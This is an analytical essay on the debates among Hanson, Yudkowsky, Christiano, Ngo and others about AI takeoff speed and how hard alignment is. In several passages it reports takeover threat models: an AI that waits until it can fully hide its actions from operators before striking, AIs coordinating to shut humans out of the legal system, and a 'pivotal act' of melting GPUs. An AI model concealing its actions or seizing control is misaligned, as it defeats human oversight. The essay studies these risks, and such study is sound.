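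Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback was too weak, since better tools did not speed up his engineering enough to produce the next round of better tools. In Häggström's rough numbers, writing might take up 2% of research, so even a perfect word processor saves only 2%, whereas the thinking inside an AI's brain might be 90% of its research. But he wonders whether the gains from speeding up that 90% would run out in the same way, leaving the AI limited by the other 10%, and he is not sure Yudkowsky dealt with this. The arithmetic supports Hanson here, because making 90% of the work instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold unless the AI can also speed up the remaining 10%.

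Hanson also distrusted predictions drawn from simple mathematical models of growth. A start-up might survey many models of demand for its product, find that nearly all predict either failure or runaway growth, and conclude that even a 0.1% chance of runaway growth justifies the investment. Investors are right to be sceptical, because very few million-dollar ventures ever earn billions. He saw the same flaw in the claim that an AI must either stall or foom. Economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth helps another. For example, more people produce more inventions, and cheaper transport allows more specialised industry, which then improves transport. Usually dozens of such factors change together and produce ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can predict infinite growth.

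A real explosion need not be local either. Hanson thought that life pulled far ahead of nonlife, and humans far ahead of other animals, mainly because innovations could hardly cross those boundaries. The first farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because information about their methods leaked to others. He expected AI to resemble farming and industry. The scenario he had worked out in most detail was a race to build ems, and he could not see how the leading project in that race could be much more than a year ahead.

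Shulman thought a year might be plenty for a government to scan a few loyal experts, run huge numbers of copies at great speed, keep their discoveries secret and extend its control to the rest of the planet. Hanson replied that early copies would probably not cooperate well enough, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions. They therefore disagreed about locality even in the future that Hanson thought most likely.

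### How the question narrowed to architecture

By 7 December Hanson had decided that locality was "the real sticking point", and he traced it to the difference between a mind's architecture (the most important and least modular features of its design) and its content (the many small modular pieces it accumulates). If AI developers follow common standards, share content, and improve their products mostly by adding more of it, the whole industry may grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project shooting ahead of the others. A team with the right insights might do so if new architecture matters much more than content.

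Hanson then supposed that an AI found twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its power and so gave it just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would multiply its power by 2^20, or about a million, which Hanson thought "nowhere near enough". Three days later he estimated that an AI taking over the world would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, though he said sixty. He reasoned that the world has roughly ten billion people, so an AI able to overpower it must be about ten billion times as capable as one person, and the AI was supposed to start out far less capable than one person.

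Yudkowsky instead estimated that programmers would spend some years bringing the AI to the critical point, that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and that it would keep growing after that. A million is six orders of magnitude, so by this estimate Hanson's twenty insights might be just enough to reach nanotechnology. Hanson's calculation, which was meant to show that foom was implausible, could therefore serve as a rough sketch of how it would happen. It isn't clear that they were measuring the same thing, since Hanson meant total capacity to do things, something like economic output, and Yudkowsky didn't define his measure.

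Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's question. He wrote that on the day Hanson posted it, he had exhausted himself on his daily walk by asking how much of AI comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He was trying either to find the reasons for his belief or to doubt it enough to reconsider. In his list of positions, he answered that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture is mostly about deep insights. Hanson, by contrast, had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" in AI research, attached to systems with too little content. The two largely agreed on what their disagreement depended on, but neither changed his mind.

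Cyc, Lenat's later project, was the nearest thing they had to a test. It set out to give a computer common sense by entering an enormous number of facts by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier work that content was the bottleneck in AI, and Hanson thought that people impressed by that work should take the conclusion seriously. Yudkowsky said that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake, and suggested replacing its English words with random strings to see what it could still do. Hanson replied that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

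Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons about AI from how babies learn. Hanson stressed how much information a baby inherits about which patterns to look for, and how much its parents then tell it. Yudkowsky pictured an AI developing in much the same way, but with substantially less built in at the start. Each could see support for his own view in the same system, and no AI in 2008 was capable enough to provide strong evidence against either, though Yudkowsky later claimed AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, as evidence for his side.

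In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. By one estimate, the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city is organised, yet nobody deeply understands why it works so well. Nobody worries that a few geniuses will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect city and use the proceeds to conquer the world. Cities work because people get many details right, and redesigning a whole city would require more knowledge than anyone has. Hanson thought the same of minds. The comparison explains his position well, but it assumes that there is no compact theory of minds to discover, which Yudkowsky disputed.

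Hanson and Yudkowsky would still have disagreed about alignment strategy if they had agreed about architecture. Hanson expected developers to test their AIs, slow down when they saw danger, and carry insurance against harm, much as the owner of a pit bull should be able to pay for the damage it does. He thought humans would keep their property even in a world full of AIs, because the AIs would need property law to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought that tests on a weak AI reveal little about how it will behave once it is strong. He also feared a takeoff shared among many AIs, because he thought they could easily coordinate to cut slow, defenceless humans out of the legal system. Even if Hanson had convinced him that growth would not be local, Yudkowsky would still have had a reason to want the problem of AI values solved first.

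### Vetted abstractions and "reference class tennis"

Hanson and Yudkowsky had no evidence from advanced AI, so they had to argue about which evidence from the past to use. Hanson wanted people to show that their abstractions gave useful insight into familiar things before relying on them for remote ones, because new abstractions are easy to invent. An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest. For example, someone packing a toolkit might consider only a hammer's weight and volume, while someone decorating a wall might consider only its texture and colour. Hanson took his own abstractions from the economics of growth, where they had been used for decades.

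Yudkowsky had proposed a different rule in November. He said that people should calculate the answer when a problem has precisely predictable parts, such as the path of a moon rocket. When a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, as with most projects, they should go by how the earlier ones turned out. He thought neither method works when the underlying causes have changed, and that the best anyone can do then is reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. He put AI in this last group. He was willing to say that minds running a million times faster would speed up technology, but not by how much.

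Yudkowsky's best argument concerned Moore's law. The law might be exponential in the number of times Mars has gone round the Sun, or in the hours that researchers have spent thinking. While researchers think at a constant speed, every observation fits both descriptions, and their predictions differ only when researchers speed up. Decades of successful use therefore do not establish which description to apply to an economy of fast machine minds. Yudkowsky also asked which abstractions that could have been tested before humans existed would have predicted human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well.

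Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson did not apply his rule against unvetted abstractions evenly. In his paper on machine intelligence and growth, Hanson modelled workers as becoming cheaper over time but never considered workers who think faster than people. Hanson answered that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers and their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many researchers are no substitute for researchers with a hundred times as long to work. He argued that the rule left him little to talk about and would give the wrong answer because it excluded redesigned minds, the factor he expected to matter most.

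Hanson's case was stronger when he asked for any test at all. In June 2008 he had tried to derive one from Yudkowsky's account of history. If changes to the search process matter most, growth should have sped up most with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. The record did not fit well. Farming and industry brought jumps in the growth rate about as large as the one that came with humans, and writing can hardly have caused farming when so few people could write. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had overinterpreted him. He said it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions, and that a change could speed up evolution without increasing the number of animals or leaving a clear mark in the fossils. Hanson replied that he hoped there were some other data to connect Yudkowsky's abstractions to if Yudkowsky couldn't connect them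 to history.

Yudkowsky did make predictions. His theory ruled out, for instance, an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. It also ruled out a large population of specialised AIs that trade skills and take off together, which was roughly what he understood Hanson to expect. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth jumps in his historical trend would not continue roughly as before.

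These methods led them to different reference classes, the sets of past cases used to judge a new one. Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought that only the origin of life and the origin of human minds were on the same scale, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept that choice. Häggström is unconvinced by Hanson's trend because there are too few data points and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. He is also uneasy about a post in which Yudkowsky defends an unprecedented prediction by pointing out that unprecedented things have happened before, which reminds him of cranks who say that people laughed at Galileo too.

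Yudkowsky returned to the subject in June 2012, complaining of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with its favourite analogy (quoted by Hanson in Hanson and Yudkowsky, chapter 60). The supply of analogies is unlimited, so the exchange never has to end. He said that Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy and that he had never managed to persuade Hanson otherwise. Hanson disputed this in February 2013. He said he took the past transitions only as a weak guide to how often such jumps occur, what causes them and how evenly the gains are spread, though he still thought that research on economic growth was the best place to train one's intuitions about the rest. Each was defending something very close to a prior, and more discussion of the same few historical events was unlikely to change either man's mind.

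### Closing remarks and the 2011 vote

On 10 December 2008, Hanson wrote that readers kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but "there's just not much there". He said the growth Yudkowsky described was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky had argued that a week only seems short to people, since a fast processor core performs about 10^15 operations in that time. Hanson replied that he felt like the woman in the Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He granted that evolution is a stupid designer and had probably left room for better architectures, but he did not think this showed how quickly anyone could find many of them.

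The next day, Yudkowsky published a list of his positions, in which he said that his core argument did not require a takeoff within a week and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". It is unclear whether he had changed his position or only clarified it. Either way, the debate about speed had become partly a debate about secrecy, on which there is far more historical evidence.

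In the last exchange of the series, on 15 December, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would make no sudden moves, think very carefully and take advice. He approved of Yudkowsky's work on the problem and agreed that someone should be doing it, even if the scenario was unlikely. But he objected that if enough people overestimated its chances, it would draw too much attention away from other important futures. Their remaining practical disagreement was about how much effort the problem deserved, which was consistent with their estimates of the risk, under 1% for Hanson and over 10% for Yudkowsky.

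In 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at Jane Street the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against it. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, so Hanson won by the usual standard. But Yudkowsky lost thirteen supporters and Hanson seven, and more people ended up undecided. Among those who took a side, Yudkowsky's share fell only from 53% to 49%.

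In a post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that the result probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. Audiences have often heard less of the case for an unfamiliar view, so its defender has more new things to tell them. Scoring a debate by how far opinion shifts tends to reward that advantage, whichever side is right.

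## The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky over takeoff speeds

Hanson argued in 2008 that growth in AI would spread across the whole economy. Christiano revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He wrote that he and people who expected a fast takeoff disagreed mainly about what would happen before superintelligence. He expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then, so a "slow" takeoff would mean that AI had a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thought this description was disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the impact they predict is early only relative to superintelligence and may still come at a late date.

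### Christiano's test

Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. World output was growing by 3 to 4% a year when he and Yudkowsky debated. The four-year period must end before the one-year doubling begins, because any year in which output doubles is itself part of some four-year period in which output at least doubles.

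He made the same prediction for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling takes half as long as the last:

| Length of doubling | Growth per year | Output at the end (1 at the start) | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 2 | 8 |
| 4 years | 19% | 4 | 12 |
| 2 years | 41% | 8 | 14 |
| 1 year | 100% | 16 | 15 |

This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, but anyone who took the trend seriously only after the eight-year doubling finished would have just six years left before the one-year doubling began. Christiano remarked that most people would call the four-year doubling "the end times". The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value,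 to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already bring economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier for an AI that could merely transform it, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. Investors would therefore fund each intermediate step, and nobody could skip them all.

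### Thresholds, and the step from chimpanzees to humans

In the log of 14 September 2021, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but thought it might come only an hour earlier or have little effect. He said that the first nuclear pile, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and that no earlier company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value. He also argued that an AI's behaviour could change abruptly at a threshold. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would wait, but it might strike once it could hide everything.

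Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden jump in capability was human evolution. He reckoned that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but not even 10% of the impact. Christiano had anticipated this example in 2018, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build things, so it could pass over large and easy gains in usefulness. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected usefulness to grow more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, which gives a reason why AI might develop differently but does not show that it will. He argued that natural selection produced a mind that could learn nuclear physics by making a fairly small change to an ape, so designs that generalise this widely must exist, and researchers might find one before weaker AI has had time to double the economy.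 His argument shows that a jump is possible, but a single case is weak evidence of how likely engineers are to make one.

In November they returned to evolution, in the log published as "Christiano and Yudkowsky". Yudkowsky said that humans could not outrun cheetahs until very late in history, so an investor interested in speed would have kept improving cheetahs and ignored humans until they were nearly ready to build cars. Investors in AI, he argued, might likewise fund profitable robots and neglect the research that leads to AGI. Christiano replied that outrunning a cheetah corresponds to being a better robot, whereas he cared about when AI could replace the people who design robots, a step he thought had no parallel in evolution. He expected AI to be mediocre at research for years before it was great, and thought that even mediocre help would be spectacularly valuable. Yudkowsky said that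 AI that could replace robot designers sounded to him as if the world was about to end or already had.

They came closest to a crux in a September log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Cotra asked what Yudkowsky would conclude if humans had mostly just grown bigger brains than chimpanzees. He answered that it would be "a pretty different world", in which intelligence was less dangerous by default. He argued that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. He concluded that our ancestors must have had better neural algorithms. Christiano thought that brain size, or more of the changes already under way in primates, explained most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Biologists could study this question without waiting for advanced AI. But the disagreement became less clear as they talked.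 Yudkowsky said his view did not strictly require a major new algorithm after the human and chimpanzee lines split, and Christiano said he might be counting improved algorithms that tend to accompany larger brains.

### An economy that turns early AI away

Yudkowsky also thought that early AI could be impressive and still leave world output on trend. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay after that was bureaucratic, so an AI that did the design in an hour would hardly help. Governments that restrict house building would still restrict it if AIs were the builders. He also thought a driverless car that can handle 99% of situations has almost no economic value unless someone builds a city around it. He concluded that AI would pay off economically only once it was clever enough to get past the bureaucracy, and that an AI that clever would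 be close to ending the world.

Christiano answered that housing and healthcare would not lead an explosion in growth anyway. He expected AI to go first into factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and data centres, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to allow this. Cotra added that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its chips, that programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and that nobody had stopped them. Yudkowsky agreed that if AI greatly sped up the whole chip-making process, this would look more like part of a foom than he usually imagined, even if world output rose by only 10%.

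This argument exposes a weakness in Christiano's test, because world output depends on both what AI can do and how much of it people allow and adopt. If regulators held AI back until it could evade them, the test would show a fast takeoff even if the technology had improved smoothly. Christiano accepted a similar point, that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

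They also disagreed about whether investors would recognise the right path to AGI. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers received a tiny share of all spending on transport research, and that AGI could likewise begin as an odd prototype alongside a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano replied that an invention like the Wright Flyer needs much improvement before it matters much, and by then it has become an industry. He regarded the atomic bomb as the most extreme precedent, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending.

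In a later log, also by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why it should matter that most innovations have little impact. He argued that the physical world determines whether some reachable algorithm can do science as well as a person without requiring huge amounts of computing power. That is true, but Christiano could still use the record of past innovations to estimate how likely people are to stumble on such an algorithm without warning.

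### Trend lines drawn afterwards

Yudkowsky complained that people can always find a smooth trend in past progress once they know the outcome. His favourite example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He didn't remember AI researchers saying a year earlier that a program was about to do this. When Christiano measured progress in "stones", the handicaps that Go players give each other, Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure to make AlphaGo look predictable.

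Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, and that each "stone" stood for a fixed difference in Elo, a rating based on results between players. By his figures, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, or sixteen years of progress in about five. After deducting for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he gave a best guess of ten years ahead of schedule. He had initially granted five, and agreed that ten was "just a lot bigger". But few people had worked on computer Go before DeepMind put a large team on it, and he expected jumps in neglected fields rather than in those where companies were already spending heavily.

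It was harder to say whose view AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol supported. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had predicted it, and Christiano went to search his old comments. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not have said in 2015 that the trend in Go was about to break. He had also gone along with superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts), who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning. A surprise favours a theory only to the extent that the theory made it more likely than its rival did, and neither man could produce the probability he had given AlphaGo's victory beforehand.

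### How long before an AI can foom

Cotra helped them state their difference more precisely, in terms of how long an AI would take to foom if left to improve itself without human help. Both agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano expected a gap of years between the two. He guessed that the time needed would roughly halve each year, in line with current progress in hardware and software. Yudkowsky expected AIs that would never foom, however long they ran, and then one that would do it quickly. He didn't think GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would foom even with a billion times longer to think. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, but expected that a later model in the series could do it, very slowly.

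Christiano pictured AI taking over the work of improving AI once it was about as good at that work as people. If human researchers had been doubling AI's output every year, the next doublings might take six months, then three, and so on. This was the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, and it assumed that AI simply replaced human researchers without having affected the physical economy first. He asked why AI should overtake people only when its doublings take ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the overall speed of AI progress, or even say what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of it.

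### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky said that people who believed arguments like Hanson's were "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could not claim such victories without predicting something in advance, and offered to bet with him on any topic in AI, science or technology.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet about Codex, an AI programming tool. Christiano expected its income to reach a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else", but neither would be surprised if Codex stagnated. Income was also a poor measure of how good the tool was, because programmers might be slow to adopt a much better tool and competition might keep its price far below its value.

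Yudkowsky predicted that language models would need a big change in design before they really understood things, while Christiano expected larger models with modest adjustments to be enough. When they went through possible changes, Yudkowsky said which ones he would call big. By his standard, researchers were already making several big changes a year, most of which brought small gains, so the prediction did not distinguish the two views. He also declined to say which ideas he thought most important, even though doing so might have won the argument, because he believed they could be dangerous and did not want anyone to try them.

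Next they listed signs that would show whether they were in the "Paulverse" or the "Eliezerverse", their names for the worlds each expected. They hid some of their numbers until both had answered, so as not to influence each other. Yudkowsky said that spending above $50 billion on a single AGI project would be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that spending $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times more likely on that view than on his own. He said they would clearly be in the Paulverse if Tesla prepared to build factories that could copy themselves, including the mining and the chips. Christiano said he would suspect he was in the Eliezerverse if AI looked very smart but added little value, if its economic growth stayed low, or if performance departed sharply from its usual relation to model size.

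Most of these signs would appear late, and few would count strongly for Yudkowsky before the end. In a comment under the first log, he explained that he expected business as usual until the world suddenly started to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would end the world smoothly. For the next few years, both views mostly predicted that existing trends would continue, so most results would barely favour either one. Christiano could win a bet on the economy growing by 10% in a year, but Yudkowsky could not win it until the world ended.

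This makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test but not false, because a theory about a threshold need not predict much before that threshold. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano, who thought the world was more orderly, should publish narrow predictions and take credit if they came true. Yudkowsky himself wanted to bet on a collection of trends, because he expected some to break upward but did not know which. They did not agree on terms for such a bet. In the comments, they eventually gave clearly different probabilities that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

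### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up a result that, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of current AI. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many, though it seemed to have reached a higher standard.

The improvement soon looked smaller. Yudkowsky asked how many frames the older method would need to match the new one, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated about four times as many. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold one year and twofold the next, so he did not find another fourfold gain shocking. MuZero had also not been the best system at learning from so few frames. The new program largely combined MuZero's method of searching ahead with another group's better way of predicting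 what would happen in the game.

Christiano said that big progress would have counted against his view if DeepMind had already put as much effort into the problem and failed. In that case, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20% chance of such progress. He said a major commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would be a much stronger challenge. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view therefore depended on AGI emerging from mainstream research. Christiano agreed, and said that work close to transformative AI would be far more crowded even than work on the language models of 2021.

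Two days later, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why the conversation had not stopped at the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky said he had first thought the gain was 10 to 100 times, and agreed that fourfold in two years was ordinary progress and did not challenge Christiano's view. DeepMind then published similar work. A DeepMind employee told the alignment researcher Beth Barnes that colleagues had tried the central idea before they were focusing on learning from little data, and had found that it didn't help. Christiano argued that these details fitted his expectations better than Yudkowsky's, and on 26 November Yudkowsky conceded, "you win a Bayes point."

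Yudkowsky added that even jerky progress looks smooth most of the time, so Christiano should win small amounts in most weeks and Yudkowsky should win back more every year or two. Suppose Christiano gives each result a 90% chance of being unremarkable and Yudkowsky gives it 80%. An unremarkable result then favours Christiano by 9 to 8 and a jump favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, so it takes about six unremarkable results to cancel one jump. Christiano agreed that EfficientZero was a small update and should be judged as part of a larger set.

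The jump that mattered might not stand out by its size. In Yudkowsky's revised story of how the world might end, researchers publish what looks like a 20% improvement, and it happens to make another project's system work for the first time. Christiano could forecast every benchmark correctly and still fail to predict an event like that.

### What each conceded

Christiano had never ruled out a fast takeoff, and in the comments under the November log he gave a 10 to 20% chance to the even more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined. He had intended "fast takeoff" to mean something more abrupt than any plausible historical precedent. A reader pointed to estimates that, on two occasions around the time of the agricultural revolution, world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the precedents, though he doubted the numbers.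 He also agreed that human evolution, in which one species won almost everything, looked more like Yudkowsky's account of AI than his own.

Yudkowsky allowed that the first general AI might be weaker than a human mind, and that there might be a strange period of months or years with "half-genius systems". He would regard 10% growth clearly caused by AI as a sign that Christiano's forecast was coming true. He also thought that AI had advanced more abruptly from 2015 to 2020 than he had expected when arguing with Hanson, and counted this as his own mistake.

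None of this settled what to do about alignment. Yudkowsky said several times that even if Christiano's scenario came first, "everyone still dies". Christiano thought the danger of misaligned AI hardly depended on takeoff speed, although he agreed that preparing in advance is more useful if takeoff will be fast. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that, near the end, he would look at the state of alignment and think "oh no this is bad".

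## The 2021 conversations on how hard alignment is

Yudkowsky told Christiano that everyone would die even in a gradual takeoff, because he thought alignment was too hard for people to get right in time. In the autumn of 2021, Ngo and Shah tried to find out why he was so sure. Both thought the danger was real but were much less confident of disaster.

The participants talked in chat channels that MIRI set up on Discord. Soares moderated Ngo's sessions, and he and Ngo wrote running summaries that the others commented on. MIRI then published almost everything. According to the preface to the first log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors reordered a few messages and withheld only the names of people who preferred not to be cited.

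In his first message to Ngo, on 5 September, Yudkowsky said that alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult" and that he hoped they could settle the matter that day. When he reread the log, he noticed that he looked evasive. He had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, and he was late to answer many of the questions Ngo had brought.

Yudkowsky also asked readers not to describe anything he said as his "main" argument, because he picks his arguments to suit the person in front of him. This came up when Shah drafted a summary for his newsletter, in emails reprinted in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah asked what role the argument did play, and whether refuting it would change Yudkowsky's overall view a great deal or hardly at all. Yudkowsky gave no direct answer in the log. The question mattered because if Yudkowsky had several independent reasons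 for pessimism, Ngo could have won the whole exchange and barely changed his view.

### Pivotal acts

Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult. He was more hopeful because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by then. He had no particular method in mind and felt uncertain over a broad range of possible difficulties.

Yudkowsky replied that he expected, at best, a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI that they could scale up to a lethal level. After that, too many people would have it and one of them would destroy the world. He concluded that somebody would have to use an early AGI to prevent this, in what he calls a pivotal act. The act must be something people can't do without AI. His example was to build self-replicating machines of molecular size that melt every GPU, the kind of chip on which developers train AI. He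 said he did not plan to do this and used the example to show how much power was needed. It would be easier to align an AI for the act he had in mind, but he said that act was also politically unthinkable.

On this view, an AI too weak for a pivotal act is no help, however safe it is. Ngo had to find one that was both safe and strong enough to matter, and he suggested an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was even more dangerous than molecular engineering, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this was a crux for him. He distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world, and thought developers might build AIs that understood the world better than people do but were much less "agentic", meaning less inclined to act in pursuit of goals.

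Yudkowsky doubted that the two could be separated so easily. He saw solving a hard problem as searching for an input whose result will score well, whether the result is a theorem or a conquered planet. He called this kind of reasoning consequentialism. A system that becomes good at such searches, he argued, has learned something that works on many targets, just as training an AI to drive red cars also teaches it to drive blue ones. He didn't think having the AI write plans and leaving the acting to people would help much, because people might carry out a plan they didn't understand that served some other goal. When Shah wrote in a draft that it was "plausible" that limited AIs could do alignment research better than humans, Yudkowsky objected that asking weak, safe systems to do world-saving work was like asking for "nonwet water".

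Ngo offered mathematics as a counterexample. He could imagine an AI that was far better than any human at proving theorems but had no goals in the outside world, and he took GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could reason a little without being very agentic. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He thought that if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of a theorem slightly beyond human reach, a system that had memorised huge numbers of shallow patterns might manage to produce one. In a comment on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which set out Ngo's position, he added that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but he saw no way for a theorem to save anyone. An AI that proved a famous theorem without harming anybody would therefore refute neither man, because they disagreed about whether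 any comparably safe task was useful enough.

They also disagreed about how wide the gap was between an AI capable enough to be useful and one capable enough to be lethal. Ngo argued that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science but had optimised them a good deal for gaining power over others, so it should be easier to build an AI that was Einstein-level at science than one that was Einstein-level at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed with "the literal truth" of this, but thought that anyone who didn't know what the two skills had in common would overestimate how separable they were.

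In his document, Ngo described a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because a system that memorises enough patterns has to start understanding them. He expected AIs to surpass people at programming, theorem-proving, many office jobs and many kinds of research while still being far from general. Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about the jump from chimpanzees to humans, which Ngo explained mainly by culture. He argued that chimpanzees evolved with almost no accumulated culture, so they weren't selected for using it, whereas AIs learn from human language from the start and so won't make the same leap later. Shulman replied that there could be other leaps, since an AI that makes fewer errors per step can complete much longer chains of reasoning. For example, if each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of a thousand steps succeeds about once in 23,000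 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time.

### Asking for advance predictions

Ngo also doubted the concepts themselves. His conversation with Yudkowsky on 14 September began with his sense that Yudkowsky was wrong about consequentialism and recursive self-improvement in a related way. Hanson had complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky's abstractions were unvetted. Ngo's complaint was slightly different. He wasn't sure the abstraction was precise enough to predict anything. If the investor George Soros told him that Soros's theory of reflexivity predicted some event, Ngo wouldn't know what to make of it, and he felt the same when Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism. Ideally, Yudkowsky would explain the whole idea. Failing that, Ngo wanted to see impressive predictions made in advance, for the same reason that people ask each other to bet.

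Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. He said nobody thinks less of probability theory because it never led astronomers to a planet, as Newton's theory of gravity led them to Neptune. Nobody would have asked Newton to show that calculus had produced something valuable before letting him use it on orbits, either. Yudkowsky said the right question was how we know that the real thing ends up close to the abstraction. Ngo answered that mathematicians and physicists apply calculus to mechanics in such a well-defined way that there is little room for confusion. He put the theory of evolution halfway between, and said that people easily become confused when they apply it to culture.

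Yudkowsky was right that nobody tests calculus by its predictions, but he and Ngo disagreed on the question he preferred to ask, because Ngo doubted that the AIs people actually build would come close to the ideal consequentialist. When they returned to the subject in a later log, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted at any time between 2008 and 2015 what AI would be able to do before AGI. Nothing in particular came to Yudkowsky's mind, and he said he didn't claim to know such things from his model except in rare flashes.

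Yudkowsky couldn't give a full explanation either. If his theory of what current AI lacked was true, publishing it would harm the world, and if it was false, an argument based on it would be unsound. He tried to get around this by claiming that learning any specifics would push a person towards his view, much as anyone who learns how brains and computers use energy stops expecting them to use the same amount. Ngo offered his own experience as a counterexample. He had found the jump from apes to humans a persuasive precedent for foom, but less so after he looked into the details. Soares asked Yudkowsky to clarify the claim or back down. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the general argument for the question Ngo cared about, and had only been suggesting one way around the dilemma.

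Ngo then proposed an experiment in which people at the tenth percentile of intelligence would study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 at answering questions. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and said a fair test would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. Ngo asked what it would mean if a later model could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said it could do so by repeating points it had read and still be unable to do science. He also had a low opinion of published science, so he could accept that a shallow AI might get papers through review. Ngo said this position wasn't unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they would predict opposite results.

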